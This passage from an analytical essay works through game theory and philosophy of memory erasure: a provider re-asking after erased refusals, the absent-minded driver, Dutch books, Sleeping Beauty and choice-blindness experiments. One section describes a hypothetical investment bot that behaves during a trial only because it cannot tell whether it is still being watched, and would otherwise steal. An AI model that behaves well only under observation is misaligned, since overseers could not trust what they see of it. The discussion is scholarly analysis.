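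Now let the provider erase each refusal and ask again, with independent attempts. An outsider who sees only the final acceptance should draw a much weaker conclusion:

| Attempts the provider can make | Chance a good proposal wins acceptance | Chance a bad one does | Probability that an accepted proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 99% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 23% | 0.82 |
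| 14 | almost 100% | 51% | 0.66 |
| 59 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.51 |

With 59 attempts available, nearly every proposal gets through, so her acceptance says almost nothing about quality. The client judges each proposal as carefully as before. (Whether her agreement still counts as consent is a separate, ethical question.)

Hiding the client's refusals does more damage than asking her again, because an outsider who knew how many times she had refused could still use her answers to judge the proposal. If the outsider knows that she refused once and then accepted, the probability that the proposal is good is 0.65. If she refused twice before accepting, it is only 0.17, because a good proposal is rarely refused twice.

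When the provider searches through possible messages, a person's agreement can provide no evidence that a proposal is good. If every proposal, good or bad, has some wording that would get the person to accept it, and the provider has time to find that wording, then an acceptance leaves the probability that the proposal is good at 0.5.

### The fund adviser with an eraser

A naive client whose adviser says "buy" every day loses 0.4 units a day on average, as before. If she remembers her results, her first loss shows her that she can't take "buy" at face value. But if the adviser erases her memory every night, she trusts the advice again each morning and loses about 40 units over 100 days.

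A warier client keeps a log. She wants to know whether the adviser follows the 60% rule from the last section, under which half of her purchases succeed, or always says "buy", in which case only 30% do. Each loss multiplies the odds in favour of "always" by 1.4 and each gain multiplies them by 0.6, the same figures as in Ko's example. If he does always say "buy", the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

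0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082

a day. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 = 3.0, so she needs about 36 days on average, and loses about 15 units in the meantime.

She can find out sooner by also counting how often he says "buy". The probability of a day with a "buy" and a loss is 0.3 under the 60% rule and 0.7 if he always says "buy". Each such day therefore multiplies the odds that he always says "buy" by about 2.3, and days with a gain leave them unchanged. Four losses raise the odds past 20 to 1, which takes about six days on average.

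The adviser can prevent either kind of detection by erasing all or just some of the log. After 100 days of "buy", the log should contain about 30 gains and 70 losses. If he deletes 40 of the losses, it shows 30 gains, 30 losses and 40 days with no purchase, which is what the 60% rule would have produced. Her bank balance could still expose him, because she has lost 40 units but the log shows that she broke even. He has to control that record too, or rely on her not to compare it with the log.

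This power works against him once the client knows about it. In the last section, a reasonably patient adviser told the truth because one bad recommendation would have ended the client's trust. If he can erase every bad result secretly and at no cost, lying never loses him future business. The client expects him to lie on every bad day, so she ignores him. He sells nothing, although without this power he could have sold to her on 30 days in 100.

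An unreliable eraser does less harm. If it works with probability *q*, and she stops listening whenever it fails, he prefers the truth on a bad day as long as

(1 − *q*) × 0.3 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

where δ is his discount factor. With δ = 0.9, he stays honest as long as the eraser works less than about 63% of the time.

Buyers can also draw conclusions from the length of a record. In the model in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, buyers think the firm may be an honest type. An opportunistic firm can delete a bad sale cheaply, but it still sells good products some of the time because a longer record makes it look more honest. As an opportunistic firm's good record grows, buyers have more reason to think it is honest, but it becomes less likely to supply high quality and more inclined to erase a bad sale.

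### A formal definition of imperfect recall

A *history* is the sequence of moves made so far, by the player or by chance. An *information set* is a group of histories that the player cannot tell apart when she has to act. Piccione and Rubinstein write exp(*h*) for the player's experience at a history *h*, so their condition for perfect recall becomes

exp(*h*) = exp(*h*′) whenever *h* and *h*′ are in the same information set

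Recall is imperfect if this fails for at least one such pair. If one history in that pair is an earlier part of the other, the player is also absent-minded.

The man with memory loss is absent-minded because his first call and his third, which follows two refusals, are in the same information set, and the history leading to the third call continues the history leading to the first. A client whose adviser has wiped her log has imperfect recall, but she is not absent-minded if she still has a calendar. She knows that it is day 37, but not whether she has had 25 losses or 18.

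*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the degree of absent-mindedness as the largest number of times a single course of play can pass through the same information set. For a man who may get up to 59 calls, the degree is 59.

The model can apply even when nobody's memory fails. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the player is an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different times and cannot tell each other everything. A supplier can exploit this by resending a rejected quote when a new purchasing manager arrives, and a child can do so by asking one parent after the other has said no.

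### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows how hard it is to say what a forgetful person should do. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

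Because he cannot tell the exits apart, any plan he makes applies to both. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel with 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* each time, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Isbell proved that in one-person problems a choice left to chance can beat every fixed plan only if the person is absent-minded.

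The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. On the plan he has made, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. So it seems natural for him to believe that he is at the first exit with probability 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. (How he should form this belief is itself disputed.) If he now picks a new *p* for the rest of the trip, he expects

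0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice the probability he planned, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences have not changed. If he adopted the new number, his belief about where he is would change and he would want to revise again. He has no wish to revise only if he exits with probability 5/9, and that plan is worth just 32/27, or about 1.19, from the bar.

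Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between the principle that a person who has learned nothing new should keep to the best plan and the principle that she should always do what is best given her current beliefs.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves set out a way to reconcile the two stages, which they developed with help from Aumann and Roger Myerson. On this approach, the driver decides only what to do at the exit in front of him. He takes it as fixed that he will follow the plan at the other one. If he exits now, he expects

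0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Suppose he continues. If this is the second exit, he gets 1. If it is the first, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. So he expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as from exiting, and has no reason to depart from the plan. On this view, the earlier calculation went wrong because it counted the effect of his choice at the second exit twice, once looking ahead from the first exit and once at the second exit itself.

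Wei Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, objects that a choice can pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test at the exit without being the best plan. In some problems, several choices pass and only one of them is best. If the driver is not allowed to randomize, no choice passes here. A driver who always continues would rather exit now, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1, and a driver who always exits would rather continue now, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0. Yet always continuing is still the best fixed plan. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out.

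Piccione and Rubinstein agree that keeping to the original plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour, but have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to the responses, they write that they had aimed to point out problems in the usual model of imperfect recall.

The planner's view implies that a client who may face the same request many times has to be much stricter each time than she would be for a single decision, because she could accept a bad proposal on any attempt. If she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting it over 59 hidden attempts, she has to keep the chance on each one below 0.09%.

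### What lost recall costs

If the driver could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would get home every time and earn 4, three times what he can earn without that memory. The loss is greater on longer roads. Suppose only the 17th exit earns him anything. If he can keep count, he always takes it. Otherwise, his best strategy is to continue with probability 16/17 at each exit, and he leaves at the right one on only about 2% of trips. As the number of exits grows, the ratio between the two payoffs rises without limit.

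Berker and colleagues trace all the loss from forgetting in one-person problems to absent-mindedness and chance, as long as the person follows the best plan available to her. Without either, she loses nothing by forgetting, because she can decide every step in advance. The client with the wiped log has a calendar, so she is not absent-minded and her loss comes only from chance. She can't plan around the fund's results before they occur or look them up afterwards.

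Finding the best plan is also much harder for a forgetful person. Tewolde and colleagues explain that her expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities she chooses. In their version of the motorway, the driver earns 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and nothing otherwise. If he continues with probability *c* and exits with probability *e*, his expected payoff is 6*c*²*e*. The researchers show that any polynomial can arise from some game of this kind, so a general method for finding the best plan would have to be able to maximize any polynomial.

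With perfect recall, a computer can solve one-person problems in a time that grows moderately with their size. With imperfect recall, deciding whether a person can achieve a given payoff is NP-complete, even if a very close approximation is good enough, so there is probably no efficient general method. Berker and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to calculate how much a person would gain from perfect recall, or to decide which memories to restore when only some can be restored. A provider that remembers everything does not face these difficulties in its own planning.

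When a forgetful player has an opponent, the game may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a footballer taking a penalty. She picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice, and she can score only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will jump that way. If she picks each side half the time at both moments, her choices clash on half of her attempts, and she would do better by always choosing one side. The game therefore has no equilibrium, whereas a finite game in which both players have perfect recall always has one.

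### Forgetting on purpose

A player can gain by choosing to forget if the other side knows about the choice. Schlegel and Sun give an example, credited to Wei Dai, of a pharmacist who meets the same customer on two days. The most the customer will pay for a pill is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the customer buys on the first day, the pharmacist learns that the customer values the pill highly and raises the price on the second. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day.

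In the equilibrium that they describe, the pharmacist charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who value the pill at 0.6 or more buy it. The next day he charges 0.6 to those who bought and 0.3 to those who did not. His expected income is

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

If he forgets each customer overnight, he charges 0.5 on both days. The customer has no reason to hold back, and his expected income rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

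The customer, however, is worse off. Over both days, the average difference between what the pills are worth to him and what he pays falls from 0.325 to 0.25. A provider's promise to delete its records can therefore be a way to charge more.

Forgetting can also protect people from threats. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts money from a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little, to scare later owners into offering more. If only one owner forgets the killings, he gains nothing, because the gang would still kill him to frighten the others. But if all the owners take a memory-erasing pill together while the gang watches, further killings no longer build a reputation, so the gang accepts low offers.

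Berker and colleagues describe a provider that is more trustworthy because it forgets. A client, Alice, is considering an investment bot with a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it behaves, it receives her money and can either invest it or steal it. A bot that remembers whether the trial is over would behave until it had the money and then steal it. Alice foresees this and declines, so both lose what they could have gained. A bot that cannot tell whether it is still in the trial has reason to behave throughout, because if it cheats, it may well be caught during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it with her money, and both do better.

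This works only if the bot cannot find out whether the trial is over, and if Alice has good reason to believe that it can't. People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and a computer program might keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest running the program in sealed hardware that lets outsiders check which code is running and ensures that it deletes what it is supposed to. They acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware. The check would also have to cover everything else that could reveal to the bot whether the trial is over. For example, if the company running the bot kept a list of finished trials that the bot could read, the bot would have a reason to steal again.

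## What to believe and plan when memory may be altered

A client who suspects that someone can alter her memory has to plan for it beforehand and decide afterwards how far to trust what she remembers. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through two rules about how beliefs should change over time. Someone who forgets breaks both rules, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes her irrational or merely unlucky.

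### Two rules for changing beliefs

The walker who listened to the rain forecast used *conditionalization*. Write P₀ for a person's probabilities before she learns something and P₁ for those afterwards. If she learns E and nothing more, her new probability for any claim A should be

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E)

*Reflection*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, concerns what a person expects to believe later:

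P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*

In words, her present probability for A, supposing that she will later give it probability *r*, should be *r*. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Her present probability therefore equals the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is. The same condition limited the fund adviser's choice of messages.

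According to *Superconditioning* (2024), one can represent a change of belief as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection connects the earlier beliefs with the possible later ones. If a person is certain that her probability for something is about to fall from 1 to 0.1, nothing she might learn can explain the fall.

### The forgotten dinner and the road to Shangri-La

William Talbott described a loss of certainty through forgetting in 1991. A woman is eating spaghetti and knows that she will eventually forget this dinner. She will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so she will give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it tonight. Under Reflection she should already give it 0.1, with the plate in front of her, which is absurd. Her later belief also violates conditionalization, under which anything she is certain of keeps a probability of 1 whatever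 she later learns.

In the dinner case a memory disappears, but Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that a person can lose knowledge even if nobody touches her memory. In his example, monks escort a traveller to Shangri-La and toss a fair coin to choose the route. On heads they take her through the mountains, and she remembers the trip accurately. On tails they take her by sea, then replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. She knows about this arrangement from the start.

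If the coin lands heads, she takes the mountain path and, seeing where she is, is certain of her route. Once she arrives, she remembers mountains, but she would remember them whichever way she had come, so her probability for the mountain route drops to 1/2. Reflection held before the toss, because she gave the mountain route probability 1/2 and expected to give it 1/2 later. It fails only on the journey, when she knows more than she will know at the end. Similarly, a provider that clients know can replace memories damages the knowledge even of those whose memories it leaves alone.

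Briggs keeps Reflection for people who are certain that they will conditionalize and that what they learn will be true. Everyone else should make a correction:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*

Here *D* is how much she expects *r* to exceed what true evidence, properly handled, would support. For the diner, *D* is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Subtracting this from 0.1 gives 1, so she can believe what she sees.

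The correction also works for persuasion. In an example that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, a woman is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that she will become certain of whatever he tells her. If he says "heads", he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. So *D* is 0.05, and she should plan using a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. A client with a persuasive adviser can make the same correction in advance, but it helps only if she writes it down or acts on it before he convinces her.

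These principles relate a person's present beliefs to those she will have later, when she may be better or worse informed. Spohn (2023) adds a principle that relates present beliefs to past ones and covers forgetting and other changes for the worse. A client who has already lost a memory needs such a principle because she can no longer prepare for the loss.

### Buying at 0.99 and selling at 0.50

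Suppose a client watches a coin land heads. Her provider then offers her, for 0.99, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She buys it because she knows it is worth 1. He erases her memory of the coin and offers her 0.50 for the ticket. She now gives heads a probability of 1/2, so she considers 0.50 a fair price and sells, losing 0.49. If the coin lands tails, he does the same with a tails ticket, and she still loses 0.49. If he repeated this with a new coin toss every day, she would lose 49 in 100 days.

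These bets form a *sure-loss series*, a set of bets made at different times that together lose money whatever happens, even though each is acceptable when offered. Philosophers call this a Dutch strategy or a diachronic Dutch book, and have used it to defend conditionalization since 1973, when Paul Teller published an argument by David Lewis.

The walker can show how Lewis's argument works. By her own lights the chance of rain after a "rain" forecast is 0.5, but suppose she has a habit of overreacting and always jumps to 0.9. A bookmaker who knows this can make three bets with her:

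1. Before the forecast, she sells him a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if it rains. The bet is off if the forecast is "dry".
2. Also before the forecast, she bets on what it will be. She wins 0.24 if it is "rain" and loses 0.16 if it is "dry", which is fair because "rain" has probability 0.4.
3. If the forecast is "rain", she buys a ticket from him for 0.90 that pays 1 if it rains.

If the forecast is "dry", she loses 0.16. If it is "rain", the payouts on the two tickets cancel, but she sold at 0.50 and bought at 0.90, so she loses 0.40 on the tickets. She gains 0.24 on the side bet, which leaves her with the same net loss of 0.16. The bookmaker needed no special knowledge of the weather to guarantee this loss.

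Van Fraassen used the same bets to defend Reflection, but replaced the forecast with the client's own future belief. If his argument is sound, the woman with the spaghetti is irrational to trust her eyes. Philosophers who reject that conclusion have to explain where his argument fails and whether Lewis's argument fails too.

### Whether a sure loss shows bad reasoning

David Christensen answered in 1991 that a person whose bets at different times guarantee a loss need not be irrational. Two people who disagree will bet against each other, and a bookmaker who arranges the bets can take a cut from both, so that together they are certain to lose. Yet nobody would call either of them irrational for disagreeing. Christensen thought the same about one person whose beliefs differ between two times.

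Even someone who learns can lose this way. Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, imagines a person who on Sunday thinks the probability of clouds on Monday is 0.5. She pays £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if Monday is not cloudy. On Monday she sees clouds gathering, raises her probability to 0.9, and pays £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is cloudy. She has spent £14 and will get back £10 or £11. The second purchase was still sensible, because it reduced her expected loss from £4 to £3.10.

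Briggs thinks Christensen goes too far, because people could not plan or draw inferences over time if their earlier and later beliefs didn't have to fit together any better than the beliefs of strangers. Briggs argues that some series of bets that guarantee a loss reveal incoherence, while others reveal only self-doubt. The way to tell them apart is to hold the bets fixed and ask how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those where the bettor came to believe something else.

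The walker's habit of overreacting is incoherent because her bets would lose in all of them. The bets of someone who violates Reflection would win in some, so they show only that she suspects her future self of error. She is right to suspect this if somebody is about to tamper with her memory. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* also rejects van Fraassen's argument but leaves Lewis's open. It requires that the bets lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, and van Fraassen's bets do not.

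In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla disagrees with Mahtani's test because people bet on what a sentence means, not on the sentence itself. He instead faults the argument for what van Fraassen's bookmaker has to know. The bookmaker makes his last bet only if the client's later probability is exactly *r*, so he must know that probability without error. If he wrongly thinks she has some other probability, he doesn't make the bet, and she may keep what she won earlier. Assuming that the bookmaker knows as much as the client doesn't save the argument, since people make mistakes about their own beliefs too. Rescorla therefore holds that someone who conditionalizes but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, while someone who updates in any other way does.

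This matters more for the theory of rationality than for the client's finances, because a provider can make money without being certain of a profit. Suppose the provider with the coin tickets sometimes fails to erase the client's memory. When the erasure works, he gains 0.49, and when it fails, she keeps her ticket and he loses 0.01. He makes a profit on average as long as the erasure works more than 2% of the time.

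In 2021, Bob Beddor defended theories on which a person has less evidence when more is at stake. Critics had objected that such a person would be open to accepting a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Beddor replied with a counterexample: forgetful people are open to this too, without being irrational.

Bradley agrees that forgetful people need not be irrational but argues that they can avoid the loss if they know about all the bets. After the erasure, the client finds that she holds a heads ticket. If she knows how the provider operates, she can infer that she bought it after seeing heads. She should then defer to her better-informed earlier self, value the ticket at 1 and refuse to sell it for 0.50.

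The analogy with high stakes fails here. Bradley describes a case where Sam rides a Ferris wheel and trusts her seat belt at the bottom, where a fall would be short, but not at the top. On the theories Beddor defends, Sam loses evidence as she rises, but she does not think her earlier self was better informed. Neither self defers to the other, so a bookmaker can profit from her even if she knows every bet in advance. Bradley proposes that a person is coherent over time if her earlier and later selves agree on which of them is better placed to judge, and the other defers.

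He also considers a bookmaker who knows no more than the client, and so forgets how the coin landed whenever she does. Suppose that after the erasure the bookmaker sells her another ticket for 0.50 instead of buying back the old one. If he remembers that she saw heads, he sells her a tails ticket. She has then paid 1.49 for one ticket of each kind and gets 1 back. If he has forgotten too, he has to choose at random, and half the time he sells her a winning ticket. On average he then breaks even on the second sale and loses 0.01 on the first.

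Bradley asks why no industry profits from ordinary forgetfulness the way insurance profits from people's dislike of risk. His explanation assumes that either the client knows about the bets or the bookmaker knows no more than she does. A provider who controls the client's information can remove both protections by remembering the coin toss himself and hiding the rest of the scheme from her.

### One person or a series of strangers

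Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* develops a view close to Christensen's into a general thesis. A *time-slice* is a person as she is at a single moment. Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He supports this with puzzle cases about personal identity and with a modest form of internalism, roughly the view that what is rational for someone depends on her own perspective. The thesis conflicts with conditionalization and Reflection, because both tie what a person should believe at one time to her beliefs at another.

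On this view, the client with the coin ticket was right both to pay 0.99 when she had seen heads and to accept 0.50 when she no longer knew how the coin had landed. Her earlier and later selves lost money together, as two people with different information might. But it would also be careless, on this view, for a client who sees the erasure coming to do nothing about it. Before it happens, she still has her information and cares about her money, so she has the same reason to protect that money as if she were about to hand her account to an uninformed stranger.

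Brian Weatherson argues for a contrary view of memory in *Memory, Belief and Time* (2015), using a variant of Shangri-La. He holds that a person's evidence does not depend only on her present condition. Facts about the past can stay in her evidence, and she can reason from them without first inferring them from how things now seem to her. The traveller who crossed the mountains could then still know that she did, since nobody interfered with her memory.

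However, a traveller with false memories would think she was in the same position. Suppose that everyone who remembers mountains pays 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if she came that way. Those who came by the mountains gain 0.01 and the rest lose 0.99, an average loss of 0.49. Weatherson may be right about what the mountain traveller knows, which would make her less blameworthy for trusting her memory than the example first suggests. But for deciding in advance how to bet, only a probability of 1/2 protects the group.

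### Sleeping Beauty

Unlike the traveller to Shangri-La, who knows how many journeys she has made, the woman in the Sleeping Beauty problem does not know how many times she has been in her present situation. Adam Elga brought the problem to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they erase her memory of the first awakening. Beauty knows all this, but nothing in the room shows her which day it is. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

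"Halfers" say 1/2. Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 awakenings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails. (A thirder violates Reflection, because on Sunday she gives heads 1/2 and already knows that on Monday she will give it 1/3.)

A client is in much the same position if her provider asks her more often in some circumstances than in others. If he offers a good fund once but a bad fund twice, erasing her memory of the first offer before making the second, a thirder would treat each offer as a reason to suspect that the fund is bad.

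Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2004 to settle the question with bets. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes them. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer thinks all these prices are fair. On heads she spends 25 and collects 20, and on tails she spends 35 and collects 30, so she loses 5 either way. A thirder values a heads ticket at only 6.67 when she wakes, so she refuses it.

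Hitchcock also built a series of bets against thirders to show that a fair test must rule out a bookmaker who knows more than Beauty. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads. Only on Monday, he sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on tails. A thirder accepts both and loses 5 however the coin lands. This works only because the bookmaker knows that it is Monday and Beauty does not. If she knew that he never makes the offer on Tuesday, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, her probability for tails would return to 1/2, and she would refuse. Hitchcock's fair bookmaker sleeps when Beauty sleeps and loses the same memories, so she learns nothing from his offers.

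That is a reasonable standard for judging Beauty's logic, but real providers rarely meet it, because they stay awake and keep notes. A thirder client is therefore safe with such a provider only if she also asks why he is making this offer now.

Halfers can avoid the sure loss in Hitchcock's original series of bets by using *evidential* decision theory. An evidential decision theorist values an act by what she should expect to happen given that she does it, while a *causal* decision theorist counts only what the act causes. When offered the waking ticket, an evidential Beauty assumes that if she buys it now, she also buys it on the other day. She would then lose 20 on tails and gain 10 on heads, so she refuses even though she gives heads a probability of 1/2. In 2010 Briggs published a proof that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both immune to sure-loss series. Conitzer points out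 that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

He drops that assumption. In his version Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday the bookmaker offers her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

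| Tickets bought | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Waking tickets | −24 (one ticket) | +18 (two tickets) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three cases are equally likely: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this. So she gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at 22 and refuses to pay 24 for it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, because nothing relevant differs. She expects

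2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

and buys. She would buy in a black room for the same reason, so she loses 2 whatever happens.

In a white room, her calculation leaves out the case where the coins produce a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, because she knows it did not happen. That is the case where buying in black rooms loses her money. On Sunday she could have counted every case and found that always buying the waking ticket loses 3 on average. The bookmaker here needs no more information than she has.

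Conitzer considers whether she could avoid the trick by denying that her choice in a white room shows what she would do in a black one. He finds this implausible unless she has a special reason to think colour affects her decisions. The trick can also work without forgetting. Two people who think alike, share a bank account and cannot communicate could fall for the same bets, as might two purchasing managers in one company.

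Abramowitz (2025) objects in *Sleeping Kelly* that such arguments are based on average winnings and leave out how much of her wealth Beauty puts at risk. For example, if a coin toss increases a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, she gains 5% on average. But if she keeps betting everything, one head and one tail together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, and she is ruined in the long run.

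So Abramowitz has Beauty maximize the long-run growth of her wealth, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. At even odds she should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails each time she wakes. She finds the same answer at both times. On Sunday she gives heads 1/2 and counts two bets on tails, and on waking she gives heads 1/3 and counts one bet. If *b* is the fraction she bets, both calculations lead her to maximize

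log(1 − *b*) + 2 log(1 + *b*)

which is highest at *b* = 1/3. Her plan and her later reasoning therefore agree, unlike those of the absent-minded driver who recalculates at the exit.

Abramowitz proves that, in this experiment, a thirder who accepts only bets that she expects to make her wealth grow can't be led into a series of bets that loses money however the coin lands, while a halfer who follows the same policy can. For example, a bookmaker could offer her a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and takes 34% of it on heads, then a bet at each waking that adds 50% on heads and takes 33% on tails. A halfer would accept each bet, but together they would leave her with 99% of her original wealth on heads and about 90% on tails.

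The result adds support for the thirders, but average winnings still matter. When stakes are tiny compared with a person's wealth, maximizing growth and maximizing average winnings lead to nearly the same choices, and a rich halfer would still accept Hitchcock's bets if the odds were slightly better. Abramowitz's proof covers the two-day experiment with identical awakenings, so it does not rebut Conitzer's case against evidential decision theory.

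### Ways to prepare

In each of these examples, a person does better if she makes a plan before the erasure and keeps to it. Beauty can decide on Sunday to refuse the waking ticket in the coloured rooms. The client with the coin can decide never to sell a ticket for less than she would have paid for it. Both can make these plans without settling what they should believe after the erasure.

A fixed plan also stops the client from selling to an honest buyer when she needs the money. A provider who knows the plan can work around it. If the client refuses to sell her heads ticket cheaply, he can offer her a tails ticket for 0.50 and take the same 0.49 from her. The plan therefore has to cover what he might do next as well as what he did last time. It also has to survive the erasure, perhaps as a standing instruction to her bank. And it has to bind her later self, who may find good reasons to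 ignore it, as an evidential Beauty would in the white room. A plan comes too late if the provider erases something before she first thinks of making one.

A record restores the lost information itself. If the client writes down "heads" and gives the note to a friend, she can check it before she sells. But a note that the provider can alter leaves her worse off than no note. He can change "heads" to "tails", and she then thinks her ticket is worthless and sells it for 0.01. The table shows how she does on each coin when the provider tries to erase her memory.

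| What the client does | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Buys the ticket and keeps no record | −0.49 |
| Declines the ticket | 0 |
| Buys it and keeps an accurate note | +0.01 |
| Buys it and trusts a note that the provider reversed | −0.98 |

If she knows that he reverses half of all notes, she learns nothing from a note and goes back to selling at 0.50. Deleting notes is harder to hide than changing them. If she writes one every day, a gap shows that somebody removed a note. If he removes only the notes that would embarrass him, she can read a gap as bad news, just as she did with the silence of the adviser who had an audited report. To avoid this, he has to remove some harmless notes too or forge replacements.

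Keeping outside records takes time and exposes the client's affairs to someone else. In the coin example, an accurate note is worth only 0.01 to her, because she could have declined the ticket. A note is worth much more when the client cannot avoid the provider, as when a patient needs regular treatment from the only clinic in town. The patient should choose a record keeper who does not depend on the clinic, since a copy on the clinic's own computer would not protect her from it.

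If she has no safe place for records, she can refuse choices she could not later undo. For the client with the coin, this means turning down a purchase that would gain her only 0.01 if her memory stayed intact. Refusing is worthwhile whenever she thinks the chance of a successful erasure is above 2%. Where the law gives her a week to cancel, she can buy now and check with other people before the week ends.

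Delay can be irreversible too, since a patient who puts off an operation may lose the chance to have it. A right to cancel is useless if the provider can make her forget it until the deadline passes. He can also ask her to waive it, erase her memory of the request if she refuses, and ask again until she agrees.

The remaining option is to discount memories by the chance that somebody altered them. Suppose a true event always leaves a memory, and the provider plants a false memory of it with probability *q* if it did not happen. Then

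P(A | memory of A) = P(A) / (P(A) + *q* × P(not A))

In Shangri-La, P(A) is 1/2 and *q* is 1, so the traveller's probability that she came through the mountains is 1/2. If the monks replaced only one sea traveller's memories in ten, *q* would be 0.1 and she could be 91% sure. Memories of unlikely events deserve less trust. Suppose a client remembers her adviser promising to waive his fee, and she would have given that a probability of 0.1 beforehand. If *q* is again 0.1, her probability that he really promised is only 0.53.

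This protects her from planted memories but not from erased ones, which leave her nothing to discount. It also makes her doubt accurate memories. A provider who wants to get out of a promise may not have to alter her memory if he can convince her that he plants false memories all the time, because her probability that he made the promise then falls back to 0.1. She therefore needs an estimate of *q* that does not come from him, such as one based on experiments on how easily people acquire false memories.

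## Experiments on false memories and later choices

A client who wants to discount her memories correctly needs to know how easily people acquire false ones. Experiments give part of the answer, but researchers have tested three different claims: that a person may misremember what happened, that she may choose differently afterwards, and that the difference may last. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A man can wrongly remember that he loved oysters as a boy and still refuse them today. A shopper can switch brands of jam a minute after a trick and go back to the old one next week. Her choice can also change without any false memory, if she notices the trick and decides to go along with it.

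### The swapped photograph

In the best-known of these experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

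Participants objected on the spot in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Unlimited time helped, but even with it, participants objected on the spot no more than 27% of the time when the two faces were quite different. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

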